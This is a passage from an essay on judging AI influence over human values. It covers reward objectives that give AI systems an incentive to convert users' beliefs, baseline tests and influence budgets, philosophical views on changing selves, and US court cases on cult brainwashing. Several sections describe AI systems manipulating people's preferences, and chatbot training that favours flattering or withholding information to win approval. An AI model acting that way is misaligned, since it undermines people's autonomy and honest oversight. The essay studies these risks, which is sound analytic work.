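| Bob's at the end (final reward) | R(θ₃, a₀) + R(θ₃, a₁) + R(θ₃, a₂) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₀, a₂) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

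### Asking people during or after the change

Under real-time reward, if the AI converts Bob, it has −100 points after one step instead of 10, and 0 after two instead of 20. After three steps it has 100 instead of 30, so from the third step onwards the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Under final reward there is no initial loss, because converted Bob looks back and gives 100 points to the conversion, which ordinary Bob would have scored at −100. Converting him is therefore the best policy from the first step.

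Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward. This training can therefore favour answers that win approval by flattering readers or hiding information from them.

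A permanent guarantee makes the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple version of their model in which a person can change only once, irreversibly, and each action has only one possible outcome. They prove that if the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than the best possible without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the higher reward continues indefinitely.

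Suppose ordinary Bob objected so strongly that he scored his conversion at minus one million. Converted Bob would still add 100 points a step, while leaving ordinary Bob alone would add 10. Converting him would give the AI a higher total after 11,113 steps, or just over 30 years at one step a day. An enforcer that added up people's satisfaction over a million years would have a reason to override almost any objection from the first generation.

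Bob could try to protect himself by making his objection larger the longer the period is. But converted Bob could then inflate his approval, and neither would have a reason to stop. This problem rests on an older dispute about whether one can meaningfully add the scores of different selves.

In another of their examples, maximising real-time reward leads to a change that every version of the person opposes. A person in state θ₀ gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. The influence makes them score everything 20 points higher, so they now give 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, yet over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points and influencing them every time earns 40. An implant that made everything feel better would have much the same effect. An enforcer that went by total satisfaction could approve of the stimulated community even if its members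 preferred to live without implants, whether or not they currently had them.

### Asking people before the change

Judging outcomes by a person's initial reward function seems to remove an AI's incentive to change his values, since the AI gains nothing by changing later evaluations that it will ignore. This protects Bob's views if they are ordinary when the AI arrives, but it protects them just as firmly if he is already a conspiracy theorist. If he later stopped believing the conspiracy theories, the AI's best policy would be to convert him back.

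This is a serious drawback in a guarantee with no end date. If the founders had signed it in a century when most people accepted slavery, their evaluations would count against every later abolitionist. Carroll and colleagues give a smaller example, a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants at the outset. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would later have questioned them.

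Consulting only the earlier self doesn't guarantee that the person's values will stay the same, either. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then lose that ambition and hate being a poet. Under initial reward, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he loses 10 points a step by his own later evaluation. Ancestors who prized discovery could similarly commit later generations to centuries of exploration that those generations don't want.

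### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which refer to how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Under one of the eight, which they propose themselves, a policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become, including selves that never come about, scores it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve for any self without making it worse for another.

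Only inaction passes the unanimity test for Bob, because each time the AI shows him the material, ordinary Bob's score is 110 points lower than it would have been, and nothing the AI does later can make that up. Unanimity likewise leaves the default in place in four of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples. The exception is Charlie, who drinks too little water. The AI can persuade him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration, and every possible Charlie prefers this to drinking as little as he does now. Carroll and colleagues still find it hard to say whether this influence is acceptable, so unanimity doesn't always settle whether a change it permits is acceptable.

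A requirement of unanimity would have stopped the AI from leading the persuaded community to its creed, because the ancestors would have objected. It would also stop an enforcer from leading the manipulated community out of its creed, because the living members object, so the veto favours whoever influences a population first.

Leaving Bob alone seems right, but the same numbers describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. When she is energised, she is glad that it nudges her, even on her tired days. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently, so an enforcer that knew only which selves approved of what couldn't tell good coaching from indoctrination.

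A richer record of people's wishes might help. The selves in this model score actions but cannot directly express preferences about how their preferences change, such as being willing to be changed by evidence but not by trickery. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that people often manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of which self to serve.

### A patient who could answer in two states

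If the selves disagree and a veto permits nothing, the remaining option is to choose one evaluation and judge everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. Its formula is the same as the others, except that every term uses a fixed state θₚ, which someone has to choose. Doctors in the Netherlands once had to make such a choice for a man with two very different states of mind.

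The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). The patient was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, deep in the brain, to control his movement symptoms with electrical stimulation. The stimulation had since made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his movement symptoms became so bad that he was bedridden. They could find no setting that controlled these symptoms without making him manic.

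The patient could live in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. He made the decision without stimulation because the doctors judged him competent in that state. He chose the mania, and a legal order committed him, in keeping with his wishes, to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital.

The doctors had a reason to privilege his lucid state that didn't depend on preferring the values he held in it. Competence is the ability to understand and weigh a decision, and a competent person can want almost anything. An enforcer could follow their example in the stimulated community by switching off the implants, waiting until people could think clearly, and asking whether they wanted the implants back.

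The answer may be yes, but the Dutch patient's decision shows that a yes might mean little. He agreed to live in a state that brought grandiose beliefs with it, which is different from agreeing with those beliefs. Similarly, a member of the stimulated community might ask for the implant because life without it was painful, and still think the ancestors were right about discovery.

Checking whether people are competent does not help in judging the other three communities. Members of the persuaded community understand their creed and can argue for it, and no switch would restore an earlier state of mind.

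Leentjens later returned to the case with two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), a Dutch article on the ethics of deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders. They point out that nearly everyone has to revise their sense of who they are at some point, for example after a divorce. They think it matters less whether stimulation changes a patient's identity than whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This makes sense for someone whose obsessive-compulsive disorder has dominated their life. But it relies on the patient's judgement after the change, and mania can feel very liberating.

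They also note that patients can stop taking a pill or ignore a therapist's advice, but depend largely on the doctor to adjust a stimulator. A patient who came to regret the change might therefore need someone else's help to reverse it.

### Choosing for a self one has not met

The Dutch patient had lived in both states before he chose, which is rare. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it love their new lives, and they tell you that you can't understand what it is like until you try it. You can't predict how much you would enjoy it, and you can't rely on what your friends say, because becoming vampires changed what they enjoy. Paul thinks real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

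The friends' testimony resembles that of the persuaded community, whose members would sincerely recommend their creed to anyone. Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become, instead of trying to predict your satisfaction. This lets the earlier self decide without relying on its other preferences, so a person could choose a change that their present values give them no reason to want. But the suggestion works only for people who get to choose. The first generation of the persuaded community was never given the choice, and their descendants were born after the change.

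Richard Pettigrew proposes a different solution in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats the decision like one made by a group whose members are your past, present and future selves. Each self has its own utilities, which measure how much it values the possible outcomes. You take a weighted average of these utilities and choose the option that scores highest on it.

Applying this method to Bob over three steps shows how much the weights matter. Ordinary Bob prefers inaction by 330 points (30 against −300), and converted Bob prefers influence by 600 (300 against −300). If each has half the weight, influence wins. Ordinary Bob prevails only if he has more than about 65% of the weight, where 330 times his share equals 600 times the remainder. The method is useful because it makes people state their weights openly. A person planning their own life can reasonably choose the weights,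 but an enforcer would be choosing them for two groups who disagree, and that choice would decide which group won.

### What people would want if they knew more

Paul and Pettigrew both consider people with limited knowledge. One could instead give priority to the judgment of a self without this limitation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version of this idea for a whole species in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes sufficiently agree.

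Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words but defeat his purpose, since he would have asked for B if he had known. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred became more like the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

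An extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky warns people not to extrapolate their friends' wishes beyond a short distance, because people are too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He would let an AI go further, but he wants distant extrapolated selves to have more power to stop things than to start them.

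Extrapolation is most useful for the manipulated community, because its members' belief in the invented wars is a factual mistake, like Fred's about the boxes. An enforcer wouldn't need to simulate their better-informed selves. It could publish the true history and see whether they changed their minds. If they abandoned the creed, little extrapolation would have been needed to find their better-informed view.

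Members of the community might keep their creed even after learning that the wars were invented, because they now think that stillness is the highest good. Extrapolating further may even strengthen the creed, since idealising people brings out the ideals they already have, including any that someone else gave them. Members presumably wish they were more still than they are, so a version of them closer to their ideal would be stiller yet. The same procedure might produce bolder explorers if it started from their ancestors.

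The stimulated community presents the opposite difficulty, because its members have so few goals that there is little to extrapolate. Learning more facts won't give a person with no aims something to want. The enforcer would have to add motives from a source other than the members' existing goals.

Yudkowsky knew that the starting point matters. He wrote that the programmers must choose the first definition of what people would want, even if humanity's extrapolated wishes later replace it. Different first definitions might all lead to the same answer, or they might lead to different answers that are equally self-consistent. He hoped to avoid giving the programmers any special influence, and he wanted the procedure to allow for moral growth, since an earlier generation had accepted racial segregation on buses.

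Starting with everyone now alive is a fairly natural choice for a contemporary population, but under a guarantee that has already lasted for centuries, those are the people whose values are in question. Carroll and colleagues, who class Yudkowsky's proposal as a privileged reward, also doubt that anyone could ever observe the idealised self it relies on. If two enforcers disagreed about what the persuaded community would want on full reflection, they couldn't settle the disagreement by asking the community.

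### Sixty approved steps

Something like the Gandhi puzzle can also arise over many generations, not just between one person's earlier and later selves. An AI that serves people's current wishes while influencing their future ones never has to act against their will. At each step, most people might approve of the next one after careful thought, but the people at the start could still be appalled by the final result.

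Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's values and replaces the rest, and approves of any successors who share at least 90% of its own. Each generation then approves of its children, who share 95%, and narrowly approves of its grandchildren, who share 90.25%, but would reject its great-grandchildren, who share less than 86%. Although every generation passes its parents' endorsement test, fewer than half of the founders' values remain after 14 generations, and only 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰) remain after 60 generations, or about 1,500 years.

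The calculation assumes that every value is equally likely to be lost and that no lost value returns. Real values probably differ in how likely they are to be lost, and some, such as parents' love for their children, have deep biological roots. If a fifth of the founders' values never changed and the rest were lost at the rate assumed above, about 24% would remain after 60 generations. But an AI that could alter people's brains or genes might also be able to change the values that evolution has so far kept stable.

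An enforcer could require approval over a longer interval, for instance by insisting that people always share at least 90% of the values held ten generations earlier. This would slow the drift a great deal, and at least 53% of the founders' values would remain after 60 generations. But the share could still fall below 5% in a little over 7,000 years, a small part of the time that a guarantee might last. To stop the drift completely, the enforcer would have to compare every generation with the founders, and with a 90% threshold all change would end after the second generation. That would repeat the fault of initial reward, which fixes whatever values people happened to have at the beginning.

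The founders' rejection also doesn't clearly prove that anything went wrong. Ancestors who opposed teaching girls to read would reject their descendants' belief in equality too. The self-directed community reached its creed over several generations, through steps its members approved of. If drifting far through approved steps were enough to make a change inauthentic, the enforcer would have to condemn that community as well as the persuaded one.

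One way to be more selective is to separate learning from other changes. People who opposed inoculation because they thought it spread disease could change their minds when they learned that it prevents disease, and still care about health as much as before. Their ancestors would probably have agreed if they had known the same facts. But if people change what they care about for its own sake, their ancestors could know everything they know and still object.

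The distinction is hard to apply because most people can't say which of their values are means and which are ends. The ancestors of the four communities may have prized self-government partly because they thought it produced good laws and partly because they wanted to run their own lives. Lessons about failed parliaments give the persuaded community a reason to doubt that self-government produces good laws, but they don't explain why its members no longer want to run their own lives. That change looks like a sign of outside influence. But the self-directed community has stopped wanting that too, and its ancestors, however well informed, might object just as strongly.

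## Judging a change against what would have happened without AI

People's values would keep changing even if nobody built another AI system. A baseline test therefore compares the values people hold with the values they would have held without the AI, and attributes the difference to the AI. Doctors judge drugs in much the same way. Most colds clear up within two weeks, so a patient's recovery after taking a pill proves little unless we know how similar patients did without it.

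An enforcer using this test wouldn't have to list forbidden methods or decide whether ancestors or descendants get the final say. It could accept a long drift away from the founders' values, as in the sixty approved steps, if the same drift would have happened without AI. But it would need to know how values would have changed in a history that never took place.

### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, define the test precisely. They compare the AI's behaviour with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. People's ways of judging events would still change under this policy, and they call the probability distribution over the possible courses of those changes "natural reward evolution". An AI influences someone if its behaviour produces a different distribution.

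Suppose a teenager has a 40% chance of losing her faith with AI and would have a 30% chance without it. On this definition, the AI influences her by raising that chance, whether or not she loses her faith. Among a million such teenagers, about 100,000 more will lose their faith than would have without AI, but nobody can tell which ones they are. A baseline test therefore works much better for judging effects on a population than on one person.

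The definition also covers welcome influence. A good maths tutor changes what pupils care about, and a therapist does the same for clients. So an enforcer that has measured an AI's influence still needs a rule for how much to allow.

### A baseline test on 200 people

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran a small baseline test on American adults. Each participant wrote advice for three people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any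 value.

The main measure was how much more weight people gave to personal concerns, such as success and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. To find the effect of the conversations, the researchers subtracted the control group's change:

**effect = (chat group after − chat group before) − (control group after − control group before)**

The conversations with ChatGPT moved people 0.43 points towards personal concerns on a six-point scale, compared with 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. After the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the difference from the control group was close to zero.

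Nobody intended this influence, so an inspector looking for lies or hidden aims would have missed it. Participants' opinions of the chatbot also didn't predict who shifted.

Between the second and third questionnaires, the chat groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group rose by 0.11, so the control group's rise accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap. The dilemmas themselves or the AI-written summary may have caused that rise. Because the control group had read AI text, the experiment shows what conversation adds to reading, but provides little evidence about what would have happened without AI.

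### Serving the people who would have existed

Carroll and colleagues consider two objectives that build the natural course of change into an AI's goals. Under the first, natural shifts reward, the AI serves the people its users would have become without it:

**total score = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(aₜ)**

At each step t, every possible version θ of the person scores the AI's action aₜ. Each score is weighted by the probability that the person would have been that version at that step if the AI had done nothing. This avoids the worst problem with judging everything by a person's initial values. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist but would soon lose interest on his own, the AI has no reason to keep him interested.

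This test fails for Derek, the would-be poet, much as initial reward did. Without the AI, he would have gone on dreaming of poetry and never tried it. That Derek would rate the AI highly for making him a poet, and the real Derek's misery wouldn't count. Similarly, if people without AI would have longed for peace and never achieved it, they might give a very high rating to implants that made everyone docile.

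The second objective, constrained real-time reward, closes this gap. The AI maximises people's satisfaction at each moment, but may use only policies that leave the natural course of change exactly as it was, so it can't turn Derek into a poet. The constraint also rules out most other actions, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

This would rule out even the enforcer's ordinary duties. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in scarcity value conformity and security more, while people who grow up in stable conditions value autonomy and self-expression more. (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses his work as one of its starting points.) If Inglehart is right, an enforcer that feeds every child, as the sample clause requires, will change the values of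 a whole generation. Both objectives also exclude any improvement over what people would have come to value by themselves.

### A budget for influence

Limiting influence seems more practical than forbidding it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI will inevitably affect what people want and argue that its designers should therefore govern how those wants change. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They propose five constraints. The layers shouldn't conflict too much, and at the end the person should endorse how their preferences changed. The AI shouldn't add to the factual errors behind people's preferences. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. The fifth constraint, bounded influence, is a baseline test.

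To apply it, the enforcer chooses a baseline policy and a measure of distance, d, between sets of preferences. At each time t it calculates

**gap(t) = d(expected preferences under the AI, expected preferences under the baseline)**

The AI must keep the sum of these gaps within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a second limit, δ.

Suppose a survey scores a population from 0 to 100 on how willing people are to leave public decisions to machines. Without AI the score would rise by 0.5 points a year, and with AI it rises by 0.8. The gap is 0.3 points after one year, 0.6 after two and 6 after twenty. The gaps at the end of each of the twenty years add up to 63, so the AI has exceeded the limit if B is 50.

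Kanwal and Tran allow the AI to be compared with something other than no intervention, and suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If human tutors would have raised the score by 0.7 points a year, the gap after twenty years is only 2 points and the sum of the yearly gaps is 21, so the same AI passes.

| Baseline | Baseline drift per year | Gap after 20 years | Sum of yearly gaps | Verdict at 20 years (B = 50) | Year the budget runs out |
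|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 6 | 63 | Fails | 18th |
| Human tutor | 0.7 | 2 | 21 | Passes | 32nd |

The population's actual values are identical in both rows. A small error in the baseline can also reverse the verdict, which flips once the baseline drift exceeds about 0.56 points a year. That drift adds only 1.2 points to the baseline score after twenty years, less than the margin of error of about 1.5 points in a survey of 1,000 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

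As written, δ caps the size of the gap, though Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ at 5, an AI could shift everyone by 4 points overnight without breaching it, while the slow drift in the example would breach it in the seventeenth year. To limit speed, the enforcer would have to compare each year's gap with the previous year's. A rule that the gap could grow by at most 0.5 points a year would allow the slow drift but prohibit the overnight shift.

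The formula also compares averages, so an AI that pushed half the population up by 10 points and the other half down by 10 would seem to have no influence. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do, would catch this. The sum also suits a fixed period better than a permanent guarantee, because a lasting shift of 1 point would use up a budget of 50 in fifty years. The enforcer could grant a fresh budget every generation, but the AI could then use each one to push values in the same direction.

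### Values that fail to change

An AI can also influence people by keeping their values as they are. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people trying to adapt as conditions in their society drifted. Each person had an AI assistant that learned their values from past behaviour and pulled them back towards those values.

For one person and one assistant, with conditions changing at a constant speed v, they derive how far the person's values end up behind:

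**lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)**

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user learns from their surroundings. With the simulation's default values (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the pull (α = 0), the lag is 20 steps, so the assistant doubles it.

Once the lag has settled, people with and without assistants change at the same speed, so a limit on speed alone would not detect the remaining gap. This is a good reason to keep a cap on the gap as well. In the survey example, an AI that stopped the natural drift entirely would leave a gap of 10 points after twenty years. The yearly gaps would add up to 105, compared with 63 for the AI that sped the drift up. An enforcer that saw only the steady score might mistake this for protecting people's values.

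After a sudden change in conditions, simulated users with strongly influential assistants stayed badly adapted but kept using them heavily, because user and assistant still agreed. These results depend partly on the researchers' assumptions that assistants pull people towards their past and that some set of values fits each set of conditions best. The simulation shows what such a pull would do, but finding out how strong it is would require studying real users.

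### When AI is part of everything

It is much harder to imagine a society under an AI-enforced guarantee without its AI than to imagine a ten-minute conversation not happening, because the AI may grow the food, treat the sick, teach the children and keep the peace. If we remove the AI but keep what it provides, the question is a bit like asking what the people of Tokyo would value if they had everything that electricity makes possible but no electricity. If we also remove whatever depends on AI, we are left with a much poorer society, whose values would differ because of its poverty. People might not even have survived without the AI enforcing the guarantee, which would leave nobody to compare.

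It would also be hard to predict what would have happened without AI. A charismatic preacher or a bad harvest can change a culture's direction, so even a very capable AI might be unable to work out what a people would have believed three centuries after the two histories diverged. If it did produce an answer, the enforcer would be relying on an AI's account of how much AI had changed people.

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice. They say that where defining it is especially hard, designers should be more cautious about influence.

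The objection is convincing against a baseline with no AI, but it doesn't rule out narrower comparisons. To find out what the persuaded community's lessons did, an enforcer can hold the farms and hospitals fixed in the comparison and ask what people would have believed if the AI had taught about failed and successful parliaments side by side. Kanwal and Tran's formula allows this because the baseline can be any policy. The enforcer would learn the effect of that one practice, but not how AI as a whole has changed people's values.

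### Where a baseline could come from

An enforcer could set aside reference communities that live without AI and track how their values change. This would show how people change without AI, provided that the communities resembled everyone else to begin with and had little contact with people who use it.

Survey evidence suggests that values in a community without AI might drift at a different speed for reasons unrelated to AI. *Cultures and Persons* reports that emancipative values, which emphasise freedom of choice and equal opportunities, have risen in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. A community without AI would probably have a more traditional economy. Suppose its survey score rises by 0.3 points a year while the exposed population's rises by 0.8. The gap widens by 0.5 points each year, and the yearly gaps over twenty years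 add up to 105, more than twice the budget. But if the exposed population would have drifted by 0.6 points a year anyway, because it is richer, the sum attributable to the AI is 42, which is within the budget.

Societies' values also diverge without AI. *Worldwide divergence of values* finds that countries' averages moved further apart over time on 27 of 40 survey questions about values. The enforcer could correct for part of this by measuring both groups before the AI arrives and subtracting any difference in their earlier trends. This works only if that difference would have stayed the same without the AI.

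Over many generations, reference communities would raise a moral problem as well. If residents can leave, those who stay will increasingly be people who dislike AI, and the comparison will become less reliable. If they can't leave, the enforcer is confining people to keep the comparison reliable. It might also have to withhold AI medicine from them, although the sample clause entitles everyone to medical care.

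Staggered introduction avoids most of these problems. An enforcer could bring a new AI teacher to a hundred towns in random order, ten towns a year. The early and late towns would be alike on average, so any later difference between them would probably be due to the teacher. But the last towns would get the teacher nine years after the first. The gap in the survey example would be only 2.7 points by then, and no town without the teacher would remain for comparison. Repeating this with every new version of the teacher would show how each version's influence differs from the previous version's, but not any influence that all versions share.

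The third source is the record of what people valued before AI arrived, which nobody can now change without tampering with the files. *Emancipating Sexuality* draws on five waves of the World Values Survey, which asked random samples of adults around the world about their values between 1981 and 2008. Emancipative values rose over that period and continued to rise in the 2011 to 2014 wave.

The survey record is short and has gaps. Many countries missed the early waves, and the political scientist Christian Welzel filled in some of the missing scores by projecting each country's later trend backwards, so part of the historical baseline is itself an estimate. Projecting forwards is riskier. A score that starts at 40 and rises by 0.5 points a year reaches the top of a 100-point scale in 120 years, so the trend has to slow down or stop, and we can't tell from the surveys when it will.

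Past trends in values also depended on other changes. According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that growing wealth predicted a rise in emancipative values, and that these values also predicted growing wealth. If AI makes a country rich, its values may change much as they would have if the country had become rich by other means. An enforcer would have to decide whether to count that change as the AI's influence.

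For these reasons, old surveys are better at showing that something unusual has happened than at measuring the size of the change. The creed of stillness, which leaves public decisions to machines, runs against the recorded trend. If surveys showed people wanting more control over their lives every decade until an AI began to teach them, and less every decade afterwards, an enforcer would have good grounds to investigate.

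### The four communities and their missing histories

If people would have invented and chosen the implants without any help from AI, then by this test AI has not influenced the stimulated community's values, even though the result is just as empty. The community otherwise seems like an easy case, because its members have few goals and children who have not yet had the operation give some idea of what the members would want without implants.

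The self-directed community is the obvious reference for the manipulated and persuaded ones, but all three end up with the same creed. Comparing their final values therefore shows no gap, which makes the lies and threats appear to have had no effect.

Kanwal and Tran's yearly sum helps if the AI sped up the change. Suppose the self-directed community took a century to move steadily from 0 to 100 on a scale of belief in the creed, and the manipulated community took twenty years. The gap between them would reach 80 points in the twentieth year before closing again, which would exceed any sensible budget. But an AI that kept to the slower pace would show no gap in any year, however much it lied. The test gives the wrong answer in this case, because the AI still manipulated the community even if the same change would have happened anyway, just as a poisoner is still guilty if the victim would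 have died of a heart attack that same night.

Using a single reference community is also a mistake, because the self-directed community's history is only one possible history. If the enforcer could find ten AI-free communities with the same ancestors, and only one had come to value stillness, the creed would seem to have about a 10% chance of arising without AI. The chance that two separate communities would both have reached it without AI would then be about 1%.

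A baseline test could add most in the case of the persuaded community, because the AI there told no lies and its motives are hard to establish. The enforcer could randomly assign some schools to teach the successful parliaments first. If 60% of those pupils grew up prizing self-government, compared with 20% in the other schools, the order of the lessons would have made a large difference, whatever the AI had intended. The test works only while some pupils haven't yet absorbed the creed from their parents.

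The self-directed community passes automatically, because its own history is the baseline. It would also pass if its members had argued their way to a hereditary caste system in which some families exist to serve the others. An AI teacher who persuaded the children that this was unjust would create a large gap from the baseline and could exhaust its budget within a few years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation, but not where people's existing path contains harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

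Their constraint on factual error partly solves this problem. If the upper caste believes the lower one carries a disease, an AI may correct the mistake, and the enforcer could exempt any change of values that follows from the correction. But some members of the upper caste may have all their facts right and still think they deserve to be served. To let an AI argue them out of that view, the enforcer would have to decide that this natural development was bad.

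## How courts, treaties and AI rules have judged induced belief

Judges and diplomats have had to rule on induced belief without complete records or any way of knowing what people would otherwise have believed. Most have tried to avoid judging the belief itself and to look for something easier to prove, such as a lie, physical confinement or missing money.

### Parents, converts and deprogrammers

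In the 1970s many American parents believed that new religious movements had brainwashed their adult children. Some hired deprogrammers, who kidnapped converts and held them until they renounced their faith. Sympathy for such methods grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder in Guyana. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) reports in *Religious Movements* that almost a third of Washington residents surveyed two months after the deaths were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families. Over a quarter disapproved of a cult that the researchers had made up.

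Other parents went to court first. California law let a judge appoint a conservator to take legal control of any adult "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". In 1977 the parents of five members of the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, used this rule to get temporary custody and have their children deprogrammed. A psychiatrist interviewed each convert for about an hour and a quarter. He reported childlike smiles, narrow vocabularies and answers that seemed to come from a fixed list, and concluded that the converts had undergone "coercive persuasion", the professional term for brainwashing. A psychologist agreed, partly because the pictures they drew for her resembled those of former prisoners of war.

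Both experts relied heavily on what the converts were now like. An expert who judged the self-directed community this way might well reach the same verdict, because its members would also seem strangely changed to their ancestors.

The trial judge granted the orders, but the appeal court set them aside. Sims (1977), in *Katz v. Superior Court*, wrote that the rule about artful persons might work for property, where a court can measure the loss, but was too vague for ideas. In an age of television and subliminal advertising, everybody constantly meets artful persons, and courts have no agreed truth by which to judge deception about religion. To decide whether faith or coercion had changed the converts' lives, a judge would also have to question the validity of the faith, which the US Constitution prohibits.

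Sims still allowed the state to impose treatment on an adult, but only if the person was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. Like the sample clause, this standard concerns only bodily needs, so it would not cover the manipulated and persuaded communities. It might cover the stimulated community, whose members depend on machines to feed them.

By the time the court ruled, three of the five converts had withdrawn from the case. While in their parents' legal custody, they had signed papers dismissing their lawyers. The lawyers could not establish whether Barbara Underwood, the first to sign, had acted freely. An enforcer that takes people into custody to restore their judgment creates the same doubt about their later decisions.

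### Lying about who is doing the persuading

Former members of the Unification Church brought the next important California case. David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, met two young men at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. They invited him to dinner and then to a farm, where lectures, exercise and group discussions filled the day and somebody accompanied him wherever he went. On the twelfth day a member told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and joined. Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked several times whether her hosts were "Moonies", and they took 22 days to admit it. She joined too. Deprogrammers working for their parents later abducted them both and persuaded them to leave.

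Molko and Leal sued for fraud. In California a plaintiff must prove a false statement or concealment, knowledge that it was false, an intention to make someone rely on it, justified reliance and resulting damage. At this stage the church disputed only the reliance, arguing that both plaintiffs knew the truth before they became members. Molko and Leal replied that by the time they learned it, coercive persuasion had left them unable to decide not to join.

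The lower courts ruled for the church without a trial, but in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (Mosk, 1988) the state's supreme court held that the fraud claims could go to trial. The orders in *Katz* would have let parents attack beliefs their children still held, whereas Molko and Leal had already left the church, and nobody disputed that their former faith had been sincere. They complained that recruiters had hidden the church's identity to get people into an intensive programme. Mosk contrasted them with a novice who enters a monastery knowing what to expect. On this reasoning, very strong influence can be lawful if people know what they are agreeing to.

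Leal also claimed false imprisonment, although she admitted that nobody had physically restrained or threatened her. She had stayed because she came to believe her family would be damned if she left. The court rejected this claim because threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

The ruling allowed a trial but didn't find that the church had brainwashed anyone. Experts disagreed about whether brainwashing existed, and Mosk treated that disagreement as a reason to let a jury hear the evidence. The American Psychological Association had argued in a brief that the plaintiffs' theory was "a negative value judgement in scientific garb", but later withdrew the brief. Anderson dissented in part in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, objecting that the court was imposing liability for religious persuasion.

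Later plaintiffs found it hard to build on the decision. A jury awarded $32.5 million to Robin George and her mother, who said the Hare Krishna movement had brainwashed Robin as a teenager, and the trial judge cut this to $9.7 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, the brainwashing claim failed on appeal because the 1988 ruling required Robin to show that the Krishnas had physically restrained her. Japanese courts, by contrast, found the Unification Church's proselytising illegal and its fundraising fraudulent, but the church continued both, according to *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*.

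*Molko* would help the first generation of the manipulated community, who believed an AI's invented stories. It would help the persuaded community much less, because their AI told no lies. Their descendants would have an even weaker case, because nobody recruited them.

### How many recruits stayed

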